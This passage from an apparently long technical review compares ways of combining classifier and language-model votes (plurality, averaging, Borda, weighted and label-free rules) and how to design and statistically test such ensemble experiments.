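| Plurality | no | 2.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Averaging | no | 5.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Borda | no | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Weighted averaging | yes | 2.2 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
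| Bayesian combination | yes | 3.2 | −0.5 | −9.1 | −16.6 |
| Zimmermann's operator | not stated | 6.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | −16.4 |

Averaging beat plurality at every group size, but the best rule changed with the size. Zimmermann's operator, a formula from fuzzy logic, was best with 3 networks, weighted averaging with 9 and 20, and plain averaging with 40.

Weighted averaging uses labels to measure how the networks' errors correlate, then chooses the weights that minimise the group's error. Forty networks form 780 pairs, which is probably too many correlations to estimate well from small data sets. Bayesian combination uses labels to build a confusion matrix for each network and multiplies the resulting probabilities as if the networks erred independently. Adding more networks trained on the same data makes this method count the same evidence more often.

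These percentages correspond to small differences in accuracy. Mean accuracy over the ten tasks was 85.5% for one network. With nine networks, it was 86.2% under plurality, 86.5% under averaging and 86.7% under weighted averaging. About half of averaging's lead over plurality came from a single task, vowel recognition, where averaging scored 91.0% and plurality 89.6%.

The training method also changed the ranking of the rules. The researchers trained a second set of groups with a penalty that discouraged networks from making the same errors. Averaging then removed 9% of errors with 3 networks and 12% with the larger groups, and plurality removed one or two percentage points less. Weighted averaging did worse than plurality with 9, 20 and 40 networks, although it used labels and plurality didn't.

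Weights were more useful when the researchers made the voters uneven. *Decision Fusion on Boosting Ensembles* (Torres-Sospedra, Hernández-Espinosa and Fernández-Redondo, 2008) used the same ten tasks but trained the networks with AdaBoost, which focuses each new network on examples that earlier ones got wrong. With 20 networks, plurality was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than a single ordinary network, and averaging was 0.4 points less accurate. AdaBoost's error-based weights, which need labels, made the group 1.2 points more accurate than a single network.

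The gap between the rules nearly vanished with Aveboost, a version of AdaBoost that shifts emphasis to difficult examples more gradually. With 20 of these networks, plurality and the error-based weights both gained 1.8 points over a single network, and averaging gained 2.0. Training more evenly matched voters improved plurality by 3.5 points, a larger gain than any change of rule gave the AdaBoost group.

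### Ranked ballots from strong and weak classifiers

A classifier that gives a probability to every option also ranks the options. *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (Cornelio, Donini and colleagues, 2019) used such rankings to combine classifiers built with randomly chosen settings. Each voter was a neural network, a decision tree or a support vector machine, which separates classes by drawing a boundary between them. Groups of 5 to 50 voters classified examples from 23 UCI data sets, with 100 runs on each set.

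The researchers measured performance by the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances two things: how many of the items given a label really belong to that class, and how many items in the class get the label. These are the averages over 22 of the data sets:

| Rule | 5 voters | 50 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average single voter | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Plurality | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Borda | 0.886 | 0.904 |
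| Copeland | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| Kemeny | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| Averaging | 0.886 | 0.900 |

None of these rules used labels to set weights. Weighting each classifier's vote by its accuracy on labelled validation examples kept out of training gave very similar results. The voters were already good, so a better rule had few errors left to correct.

Averaging scored lower overall mainly because of the tasks with two options, where it scored 0.857 against 0.872 for majority rule. More than a third of that gap came from one data set, Spambase, where the task is to recognise junk email. Averaging scored 0.880 there and its results varied widely between runs, while majority rule scored 0.942 with little variation. Some of the randomly built classifiers may have assigned high confidence to wrong answers. On tasks with more than two options, averaging and plurality both scored about 0.94.

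Borda's rule beat plurality by 0.017 on a data set of cars with seven classes, but lost by 0.039 on vowels with 11 classes and by 0.028 on letters with 26. If a classifier has learned to recognise the letter Q, its ranking of B and M as alternatives may still be uninformative, but Borda's rule counts that part of the ranking too.

Ranked ballots did much better with weak voters. Zuchniak (2022), in *Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles*, a doctoral thesis, trained 3,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and saw only 10,000 training images, one-sixth of the full set. Zuchniak stopped the training early to keep the networks weak, then repeatedly drew groups at random and compared five rules:

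| Rule | 5 networks | 25 networks | 55 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 58.6% | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| Borda | 61.1% | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Single transferable vote | 58.3% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Copeland | 60.0% | 68.1% | 69.9% |
| Averaging | 62.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |

No rule in this table used labels, and with 55 networks both Borda and averaging beat plurality by more than three points. A likely reason is that a barely trained network often misses the correct digit but still ranks it second or third, and plurality discards that information. The rankings were nearly as useful as the probabilities in the larger groups, but less useful with only five voters. Going from 25 to 55 networks raised plurality's accuracy by only 1.6 points, which suggests that the networks shared many of their errors.

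The choice of rule hardly matters on the same digits when the voters are strong. *New voting functions for neural network algorithms* (Tajti, 2020) combined groups of 2 to 40 well-trained networks in about a million votes. On 10,000 test images, a single network made an average of 28.1 errors. Plurality reduced this to 22.5, Borda to 22.4 and averaging to 21.8. Another rule used loss-based weighting, with labels that the networks had already learned from. It weighted each network's probabilities by 1 divided by the number of training images the network got wrong, and made 21.9 errors, slightly more than averaging with equal weights.

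### Overconfident and undertrained networks

Averaging and plurality react differently to particular defects in the voters. Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They also tested the Super Learner, which chooses weights for the networks' outputs by minimising the group's log loss on 5,000 labelled validation images. The final accuracies are for 10,000 other images:

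| Voters | Plurality | Averaging | Super Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small networks of one design | 90.00% | 90.68% | 90.73% |
| One small network at four stages of training | 84.85% | 86.14% | 86.79% |
| Good networks of several designs | 94.33% | 94.55% | 94.69% |
| The same, plus one overconfident network | 94.13% | 89.74% | 94.75% |
| Good networks, plus five undertrained ones | 87.20% | 90.07% | 94.77% |

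The four small networks in the first row were each right about 88% of the time, so every rule improved on them. In the second row, the voters were four versions of one network, which was right 78% of the time at the earliest stage and 87% at the last. Under plurality, the three earlier versions could outvote the final one, and the result was less accurate than the final version alone.

The five undertrained networks shared one design and were right about 83% of the time. Ju and colleagues list four good networks alongside them, but the accuracy they give for the best one matches a fifth network, so the undertrained networks were about half of the voters. They lowered plurality's accuracy by seven points. Averaging lost less accuracy, probably because the good networks were more confident when the undertrained ones were wrong. The Super Learner lost none, because it could use labelled images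 to give the undertrained networks little weight.

The overconfident network had the opposite effect. It was right only 87% of the time but usually gave its answer a probability near 1. In the paper's examples, the other networks never gave the correct option more than 0.232. With ten options, that is almost exactly the ceiling that results from applying softmax twice. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, by taking e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Applying it again to a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the other nine gives

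e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.232

for the first option and 0.085 for each of the others. The other networks may therefore have seemed underconfident only because of how the researchers processed their outputs.

Whatever the cause, the different scales explain the result. Each of the other networks could put its top answer ahead by at most 0.147, so seven of them would have been needed to outweigh the overconfident network when it was nearly certain, and there were at most five. Plurality gave that network one vote and lost only 0.2 points.

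The same mismatch would have spoiled simple weights based on log loss. The overconfident network had the lowest log loss, 0.58 against more than 1.5 for the others, although it was the least accurate. Weights of 1/loss would have given it more than twice the weight of any other network. When Ju and colleagues chose the single network with the lowest log loss on the validation images, they got the overconfident one, and accuracy fell from 93.99% to 86.77%. Choosing by error rate kept the best network. The Super Learner also used log loss, but measured it on the networks' combined answer.

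Kovács, Gunics and colleagues found that groups of neural networks that averaged their outputs lost little accuracy when one network was missing or corrupted.

### Averaging raw scores

A group can also average the networks' raw scores, called logits, before the softmax step. The logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a number that is the same for every option, so averaging logits picks the same winner as geometric averaging. *StableTTA* (2026) gives an example in which plurality, averaging probabilities and averaging logits pick three different winners from the same three sets of scores. Such a case is easy to construct:

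| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Network 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Network 3 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Plurality (votes) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Averaging logits | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

C has the most votes, B has one very confident supporter, and A is the only option that no network almost rules out.

In recent work, averaging logits has often done best. *StableTTA* describes it as generally the most effective of the three rules when all the outputs come from a single model. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports the same for groups of networks that each specialise in one type of input. Averaging logits was more accurate than averaging probabilities at every group size, even though it uses no labels to combine the networks. Averaging probabilities improved when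 the networks were first calibrated, by rescaling their logits to minimise the loss on labelled validation examples, but it was still less accurate than averaging logits.

For the group with the overconfident network, Ju and colleagues also found that averaging scores (92.2%) did better than averaging probabilities (89.7%), but plurality did better than both.

### Classifiers that are wrong together

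Averaging and ranked rules usually fail when most voters confidently make the same mistake. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) tried to adapt the surprisingly popular rule to this case. The rule uses each voter's prediction of how the others will vote. Classifiers don't produce such predictions, so Luo and Liu trained extra models to make them.

Their first method, Heuristic Machine Truth Serum, works in four steps:

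1. Train the classifiers on labelled examples as usual.
2. For each classifier and each training example, calculate the share of the other classifiers that agree with it.
3. Train regression models, which predict numbers, to estimate this share from the example's features.
4. On a new item, average the predicted vote shares and pick the surprisingly popular option. If there are several, pick the one that exceeds its prediction by the most.

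The added steps use only the classifiers' answers, not the correct ones. The second method, Discriminative Machine Truth Serum, uses correct answers to train another network to recognise examples on which the majority is wrong, then reverses the majority's decision on similar items.

The voters were 15 classifiers, three from each of five families, including small neural networks. Luo and Liu flipped 6%, 8% or 10% of the labels in the training data to make the classifiers weaker and more varied. They tested the methods on 12 data sets. For each method, they compared the number of additional correct answers it gave over majority or plurality voting with the number of items on which the classifiers were closely divided.

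The first method gave 121 more correct answers, with 756 closely divided items, and the second gave 131 more, with 522. On Spambase, which has about 2,300 test items, the first method corrected a net 48 answers out of 149 and the second 70 out of 76, raising accuracy by about two and three percentage points respectively. On most of the other data sets, the gain was fewer than ten items.

The figure of 70 out of 76 means the majority was wrong on at least 70 of those closely divided emails. Errors this regular are easy to correct with labels, because the extra network only has to learn to follow the minority. Without labels, a group would not learn that this was the right correction.

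The reason the first method should work is also less clear for classifiers than for people. The original rule relies on voters being unsure how others will vote. But once a set of classifiers is trained, an item's features determine their votes. A perfect regression model would predict those votes exactly, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. The method therefore depends on the regression models' mistakes, which may happen to be useful.

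Luo and Liu compared the methods with other ways of combining classifiers on three of the data sets. The first method classified 96.1% of breast cancer cases correctly, and a weighted majority vote classified 95.1% correctly, a difference of about three patients. On German credit records, the figures were 77.2% and 74.8%.

### Grading three networks without labels

Another use of a group's answers is to grade its members. NTQR's *Tutorial* compares two ways to do this with three neural networks that classified 22,373 census records as "a" or "b". NTQR is a software package for evaluating classifiers without an answer key. One method treats the majority's answers as correct. The other is the algebraic method for independent errors. Neither uses labels, but the tutorial also gives the true counts, so it is possible to check both:

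| | True value | Majority treated as correct | Algebraic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "a" records | 9.4% | 31.6% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy of network 1 | 64.3% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy of network 2 | 69.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy of network 3 | 69.1% | 79.0% | 70.3% |

Scoring the three networks against their majority answer makes each look about 10 points better than it is, because the networks often mistake a "b" for an "a" and their shared mistakes count as correct. Because "b" records are so common, even a moderate error rate on them produces far more false "a" answers than there are real "a" records. Only 1,840 of the 7,080 records that the majority labels "a" are really "a".

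As in Corrada-Emmanuel's experiment, the algebraic estimates imply that the group should answer "a" only when all three networks do. This rule would be right on 91.3% of records, compared with 75.4% for majority voting and 90.6% for always answering "b".

The developers chose this run out of 100 because it was "particularly good", and they say the estimates are sometimes less accurate. The method's exact answer for the share of "a" records was irrational, so the errors were not exactly independent. In the other runs, treating the majority as correct also greatly overestimated the share of "a" records.

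*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) supports the view that a group's own answers make a poor answer key. Its method estimates classifiers' performance from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In a test with 500 sets of three simple classifiers, it consistently gave better estimates than treating the group's combined answers as correct. The researchers also tried a standard technique for detecting which classifiers depend on one another. It flagged every classifier as dependent on all the others, and the resulting model was too complex to fit reliably.

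Label-free estimation can also combine answers from different parts of a single network. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) attaches small classifiers to different layers of a network trained on partly wrong labels, then combines their answers with Dawid and Skene's method instead of averaging them.

### Which rules beat plurality

This table compares other rules with plurality on the same voters. The differences are in percentage points of accuracy, except those from Cornelio and colleagues, which are in hundredths of the F1-score.

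| Study | Voters and their main defect | Rule | Difference from plurality | Labels used for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres-Sospedra and colleagues, 2005 | 9 similar networks | Averaging | +0.3 | no |
| | | Weighted averaging | +0.5 | yes |
| Torres-Sospedra and colleagues, 2008 | 20 uneven networks (AdaBoost) | Averaging | +1.4 | no |
| | | AdaBoost's weights | +2.9 | yes |
| Cornelio and colleagues | 50 mixed classifiers, mostly good | Borda | −0.2 | no |
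| | | Averaging | −0.7 | no |
| Zuchniak | 55 weak networks | Borda | +3.8 | no |
| | | Averaging | +3.4 | no |
| Tajti | 2 to 40 strong networks | Averaging | +0.01 | no |
| | | 1/training errors | +0.01 | training labels |
| Ju and colleagues | Good networks and one overconfident one | Averaging | −4.4 | no |
| | | Super Learner | +0.6 | yes |
| | Good networks and five undertrained ones | Averaging | +2.9 | no |
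| | | Super Learner | +7.6 | yes |
| Luo and Liu | 15 classifiers with shared errors (Spambase) | Heuristic Machine Truth Serum | about +2 | no |
| | | Discriminative Machine Truth Serum | about +3 | yes |
| NTQR | 3 networks biased towards a rare option | "a" only if unanimous | +16 | no |

Averaging produced a clear gain in one group and the largest loss in the table in another, though the good networks in the two groups were much the same. Without labels, a user could see that one network was far more confident than the rest, but not whether its confidence was justified.

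## What small neural-network experiments can and cannot show

The networks in most of these experiments had whatever defects their training produced, so it is often unclear why one rule beat another. An experiment would be more informative if the researchers gave the networks a known defect, predicted how each rule would perform, and used the answer key only to score the final answers.

### Four groups with the same average accuracy

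Suppose the task is to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, which are equally common, and each ensemble has eleven small networks. An experimenter could train four kinds of ensemble:

- **Independent noise.** Each network learns from labels with its own random mistakes, and is right on 67.5% of new digits.
- **Uneven noise.** Three networks learn from fairly clean labels and are right 90% of the time. The other eight learn from bad ones and are right 59% of the time.
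- **A lean towards one class.** The training labels call many 3s "8", so every network is right on 95% of 8s but only 40% of 3s.
- **A shared defect.** A quarter of the digits have a grey patch in one corner, and most of the patched training images carry the wrong label. Every network is right on 80% of ordinary digits and 30% of patched ones.

The average network is right about 67.5% of the time in every group, so average accuracy can't explain any difference between them. If the networks otherwise err independently, the theory from the earlier sections predicts these accuracies:

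| Group | Majority rule | Log-odds weights, with a key | Dawid–Skene, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Uneven noise | 90.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Lean towards "8" | 62.3% | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| Shared defect | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |

As in the earlier examples, log-odds weights help only when the voters' accuracies are uneven, while Dawid and Skene's method can also correct the lean. No rule in the table helps with the shared defect. Even a rule given all the error rates could not beat the majority in that case using the votes alone, because a patched 3 gets much the same votes as an ordinary 8.

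We can't predict a single figure for averaging because its result depends on the networks' confidence. It should beat majority rule under independent or uneven noise if networks are more confident when they are right. With the shared defect, it should fail on the patched digits unless the few networks that get them right are much more confident than the rest. Borda's rule is the same as majority rule when there are two options, so testing it would require a version with all ten digits. In that version, it should beat plurality if networks that miss the correct digit usually rank it second.

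Some results would count against these predictions. If a rule that used only the votes scored well above 89% under independent noise, either labels had leaked into it or the networks were not equally accurate. If majority rule beat a single network in the leaning group, the errors would lack the structure the experimenter intended. A score below 89% under independent noise is quite likely, because some digits are hard for every network. The shortfall would show how much those shared errors lowered accuracy.

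The experimenter also has to check that the networks reach the intended accuracies. A network that learns from labels with 30% random mistakes may average them out and be right on nearly every new digit, or memorise them and do much worse. The experimenter needs a separate set of labelled digits to tune the noise and must never give that set to the label-free rules.

### Comparing two rules on one ensemble

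Suppose averaging and majority rule disagree on 300 of 10,000 test digits. With two options, exactly one of them is right each time. If averaging is right on 170 and majority rule on 130, averaging is ahead by 40 digits, or 0.4 percentage points. If the two rules were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √300, about 17.3. This gives

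z = (170 − 130)/√300 ≈ 2.3,

and a lead this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

This is essentially McNemar's test, which Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives in a slightly more cautious form:

(|170 − 130| − 1)²/(170 + 130) = 5.07.

The result is significant at the 5% level because it exceeds 3.84. With more than two options, the two rules can disagree on an item and both be wrong. The test leaves those items out.

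Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of digits would waste most of this information. If the rules scored 90.4% and 90.0%, that comparison would give a z of only about 0.95. It doesn't take into account that the rules gave the same answer on 9,700 digits, so those digits can't show which rule is more accurate.

### Why whole ensembles need retraining

The z of 2.3 is evidence about these eleven networks, and another eleven from the same training procedure might favour majority rule. Dietterich lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test items, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning method, and mislabelled test items. McNemar's test doesn't measure the variation from training data or from the learning method, so Dietterich recommends it mainly for methods that take too much computing to run more than once. Small networks take little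 enough computing to be retrained many times.

Suppose the experimenter trains ten complete ensembles, each with new random settings and newly drawn label noise, and averaging's lead over majority rule in each one, in percentage points, is

0.4, −0.1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4.

The mean lead is 0.19 points and the standard deviation is 0.31. The paired t-test, which *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) also uses to compare repeated runs, divides the mean by its standard error:

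t = 0.19/(0.31/√10) ≈ 1.96.

The apparent advantage in the first ensemble is not statistically significant across all ten, where t must exceed 2.26 at the 5% level. If the true lead is 0.19 points, the experimenter would need about 23 ensembles for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Pooling the disagreements would overstate the evidence, because the ten ensembles judged the same digits and the lead varied more between them than coin tosses would explain. If the rules disagreed on 300 digits in every ensemble, pooling would give 3,000 disagreements with a net lead of 190, and z would be 3.5. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, similarly notes that its 200 test questions are no substitute for 200 independent training runs.

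Retraining matters most for weak networks, because undertrained networks, which researchers often use as weak voters, differ in quality from one run to the next. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes through the training images, the networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Almost all of this came from chance in which images were in the test set, and networks that did well on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other. After only four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while this kind of chance would explain only 0.22.

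Differences in accuracy between random seeds are as large as many of the gaps between voting rules. Picard (2021) found in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* that the seed alone could produce a gap of half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. Two rules applied to the same networks share much of this variation, so the gap between them should usually vary less than either rule's accuracy, but only retraining the networks with new seeds can show how much it varies.

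In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) describe a separate test for the claim that two rules are equally good. The researcher first chooses a margin too small to matter, then accepts the rules as equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. In the ten-ensemble example, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.37 points, so the test does not show that the rules are equivalent to within 0.2 points either.

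Showing that two methods are equivalent can take many more runs than researchers usually make. Knopov had earlier compared two training methods with two runs each, and Knopov and Shvai calculate that this design had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within the chosen margin. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method. If results varied as much as in the ten-ensemble example, showing that two rules are within 0.1 points of each other would take about 80 ensembles.

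### Labels that a rule is not supposed to have

A rule can use the answer key indirectly when researchers tune its settings. The clearest evidence comes from weak supervision, which trains a model on weak labels, meaning easily produced but error-prone ones such as those from keyword rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested several such methods on eight language data sets. When the researchers chose the settings using correctly labelled validation examples, every method beat the weak labels it had learned from. When they chose the settings using only weak labels, the methods barely improved on those labels and did no better than with random settings.

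The correct labels were also more useful for training than for tuning. On most of the data sets, training directly on about ten correctly labelled examples per class matched or beat the more elaborate methods, which used the same examples only for tuning. *SepLL* (2022), which introduces another weak-supervision method, acknowledges that it uses labelled data to decide when to stop training, and that this would be impossible without any labels.

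Herde and colleagues found good settings for crowd workers' labels without using correct labels, so whether label-free tuning works may depend on the kind of label noise. An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing every setting before looking at the answer key. If a rule needs some correct labels, the comparison is fair only if a simple alternative, such as log-odds weights, uses the same ones.

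It also helps to group rules by the information they use. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) does this for ways of combining marks. The mean and the median use the marks alone, a weighted mean also uses each marker's accuracy on earlier work, and the surprisingly popular rule uses the markers' beliefs about one another. If a weighted mean performs best, the extra information may be the reason rather than the formula.

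### Agreement, chosen defects and shared training

Scoring networks by their agreement with the group favours those that share its errors, as happened with the earlier bloc of three voters. If a twelfth network without the defect joined the shared-defect group, it would be right on 80% of all digits but agree with the majority of the other eleven on only 66%. A twelfth network with the defect would be right on only 67.5% but agree with that majority on 76%. *Adversarial Label Learning* (2018) warns of the same danger in weak supervision.

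The choice of defects can also determine which rule appears best. Across the four groups in the table, Dawid and Skene's method beats majority rule by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Without the leaning group, its average advantage is 2.4 points. Neither figure is an estimate of how well the method would do on networks in ordinary use, because nobody knows how common each defect is among them. Artificial noise also tends to satisfy the assumptions behind label-free methods, such as independent errors within each class, and *SepLL* calls assumptions of this kind typically unrealistic. A harder test would have one researcher choose the defects and another, who didn't know them, choose the rules.

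Networks with the same design and training data share many errors even when nobody plants any. Jordan's results make it possible to estimate how many. Let e be the share of networks that get a particular image wrong. Over a whole test set, the correlation between two networks' errors is

ρ = (variance of e)/[average e × (1 − average e)].

The fully trained networks were wrong on 5.6% of images on average, so the denominator is about 0.053. The spread of their test scores implies that e(1 − e) averages 0.021 over the images. Subtracting this from 0.053 gives the variance of e, 0.032, so ρ is about 0.6. By the earlier formula for effective votes, even an unlimited number of such networks would count as only about 1.7 independent ones. On one image, only 36% of the 60,000 networks were right.

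Training networks on different images and with different designs should lower this correlation, but experimenters still need to measure it. More retraining also can't show whether a result is peculiar to one test set. Knopov and Shvai point out that if a test set happens to favour one method, more runs don't reduce that advantage. A claim about neural networks in general therefore needs several data sets as well as many ensembles.

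### Networks that learn to count votes

Some experiments use a neural network as the voting rule instead of as a voter. In *Neural networks would 'vote' according to Borda's Rule*, Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016) trained small networks on random elections with 7, 9 or 11 voters and three to five options. Each training example paired a set of ranked ballots with the winner under a particular rule. The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 new elections and compared their choices with those of several known rules.

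The networks matched Borda's rule most often, even when they were trained on plurality winners. With three options and seven voters, networks trained on plurality picked a Borda winner 97% of the time and a plurality winner 87%. With five options and eleven voters, the figures were 94% and 72%. All these percentages are high because the rules often agree.

This doesn't show that Borda's rule is more accurate. An option was correct in these elections only if it won under the rule that supplied the winners for training, so the networks trained on plurality were making mistakes when they chose a different option. Burka and colleagues caution that the result may only reflect how well the network's structure suits Borda's rule. The networks received each ballot as a list of pairwise comparisons, and an option's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins. Counting first places is harder with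 the five hidden neurons that the three-option networks had, because a network must detect which option wins all its comparisons on each ballot.

The amount of training also affects which voting rule a network resembles. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) report that Burka and colleagues' networks trained on elections with a Condorcet winner resembled Borda's rule with up to 1,000 examples but Copeland's rule with more. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's own networks, which were much larger and were each trained on about three million elections, learned plurality more accurately than Borda's or Copeland's rule.

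The networks could imitate a voting rule accurately and still be unfair. One design averaged the ballots before processing them, so it treated all voters alike. After training on plurality, it was 95.4% accurate, but it violated neutrality in 19.5% of elections, which means that renaming the options could change which one won. This never happens under plurality itself. The test was strict, because a single failure in 50 random renamings counted as a violation. If each renaming had carried an independent 4.6% chance of a mistake, the network would have failed the test in about 90% of elections, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain elections.

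Hornischer and Terzopoulou also trained networks without example winners, by penalising them for violating fairness conditions. To guarantee neutrality, they averaged the best network's outputs over every renaming of the options. The resulting rule satisfied five conditions 87.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.8% for plurality, 86.5% for Borda's rule and 88.6% for Stable Voting, a recent rule based on head-to-head contests. Its winners differed from those of each existing rule in the comparison at least about 9% of the time. This is a good way to search for new voting rules, but it does not measure how often those rules find a correct answer.

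### Fairness inside an ensemble

The same conditions can apply to an ensemble whose voters are networks. *A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms* (Pennock, Maynard-Reid and colleagues, 2000) proved that with three or more classes, several apparently harmless conditions together allow only a dictatorship, in which one classifier always decides. A weaker set of conditions allows only weighted averaging. With two classes, similar arguments support majority and weighted majority voting. Experiments on stock-market data showed that ensembles of classifiers can produce the classic voting paradoxes.

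The experiments also showed that combining classifiers can create a connection that is absent from each classifier's own forecast. For example, suppose two networks estimate whether a photograph was taken at night and whether it shows an owl, and each treats the two as unrelated. The first gives each a probability of 90%, so its probability for both is 81%. The second gives each 10%, so its probability for both is 1%. Averaging the forecasts gives a 50% chance of each and a 41% chance of both. The combined forecast therefore gives an 82% chance of an owl if the photograph was taken at night, although the time of day makes no difference in either network's forecast.

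Such a result could matter to someone who wants to know what an ensemble has learned about owls, but it doesn't show which rule labels the most photographs correctly.

### Hidden labels for questions of value

A network experiment needs an answer key to measure accuracy, but a question of value may have no correct answer. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers how an AI system could behave well if there is no fixed set of human values for it to learn. It compares three proposals. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms describe how people who can't compare their utilities directly might still settle on a convention. Richard Pettigrew combines the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Abram Demski proposes repeated rounds in which AI systems evaluate one another, starting from a standard that humans set.

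The post compares the proposals on whether they lead to desirable behaviour and whether they leave room for values to change. It favours Demski's as a starting point and says a later post will report the results of a small experiment comparing all three. In late October 2026, the author's LessWrong page still listed only the original post, so the preference for Demski's proposal is supported only by argument.

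One of the post's examples shows why such an experiment would be hard to score. A person is deciding how much income to save for retirement, and the three selves value the options differently:

| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 25%, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 |

The weights decide the result, as they do in a weighted vote among networks. A network's weight can be based on its measured errors, but the future self has made no errors to measure. Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely a person is connected to each self, for example through the sacrifices a past self made, and an answer key could not confirm that this is the right basis.

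Suppose an experimenter asks 100 people each question of value and uses the majority's answer as the hidden label. Plurality among those 100 people would score 100% by definition, and a rule that gave more weight to a minority of 40 would lose points whenever it changed the result. The experimenter can still use these labels to test whether a panel of eleven networks predicts what most of the 100 people think, which is a factual question.

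The experimenter could instead invent voters with known utilities and hide the utilities from the rule. Suppose option A gives three voters utilities of 10, 10 and 0, while option B gives each of them 6. A wins the vote by two to one. A is also correct if the answer key is defined as the option with the highest total utility, by 20 to 18, but B is correct if the key is defined as the option that is best for the worst-off voter. The experiment can measure how well a rule meets either standard, but the experimenter has to choose the standard first.

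Testing a rule against fairness conditions, as Hornischer and Terzopoulou do, needs no answer key, but it involves a similar choice about how much weight to give each condition. Their average weights all five conditions equally, and Borda's rule scores 86.5% to Copeland's 85.6%. But Copeland's rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, while Borda's did so 95.5% of the time, so a group that cared most about that condition would rank Copeland's higher.

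## Experiments with panels of large language models

Researchers who train small networks can choose the voters' defects, but large language models already have defects from their training, and models from different companies were often trained on similar text. In most experiments with panels of these models, the voters answer multiple-choice questions or act as judges, grading other models' answers or picking the better of two.

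### Inverse surprising popularity

The surprisingly popular rule needs each voter to predict how the others will vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* replaces these predictions with counts of how often one model chooses an option when another model chooses a particular option. It then changes the rule itself. The new rule, inverse surprising popularity, works like this:

1. Shuffle the options in every question, so that each position is equally likely to hold the correct one.
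2. Put many questions to all the models and count, for each pair of models, how often one gives each answer when the other gives a particular answer.
3. On the question to be decided, replace each model's answer with one that it did not give. If model 1 said A, look up how often model 2 says A when model 1 says B. With more than two options, average over all the answers that model 1 did not give.
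4. Use these figures to calculate an expected number of votes for each option.
5. Choose the option whose real vote count exceeds its expected count by the most.

The ordinary surprisingly popular rule, adapted to models in the same way, uses the answers that the models really gave in step 3.

It isn't obvious why imagining the wrong answers should help, but the two-option case makes it clear. Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on a share q of questions, and model 1 votes for A. Step 3 then predicts a vote for A from model 2 with probability 1 − q and a vote for B with probability q. Model 1's vote therefore lowers the expected count for A whenever q is above one half, which makes A look better. Adding up these effects over all the other models, model 1's vote increases A's lead over B by

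1 + (average of 2q − 1 over the other models) = 2 × model 1's average agreement rate.

With two options, inverse surprising popularity is thus a weighted vote in which each model's weight is proportional to how often it agrees with the others. By the same calculation, the ordinary rule weights each model by how often it disagrees with the others. If errors are independent and the models beat chance, the more accurate models agree with the others more often, so the inverse rule gives them more weight than the less accurate ones, and the ordinary rule gives them less.

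The paper tests this on 10,000 simulated questions with four independent voters:

| Voter's accuracy | Average agreement with the others | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 61% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 64% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.20 |

With two options, majority rule was right 85.1% of the time, the inverse rule 90.5%, the ordinary surprisingly popular rule 79.9%, and the best voter 90.3%. The optimal weights, which require knowing each voter's true accuracy, were right 91.4% of the time.

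Three votes beat one under every set of weights here, so the four rules differ only when the voters split two against two, which happens on about 21% of questions. Majority rule then picks at random, while the inverse rule follows the pair with the higher agreement rates. The inverse rule's one mistake is to prefer the voters with 70% and 80% accuracy to those with 60% and 90%.

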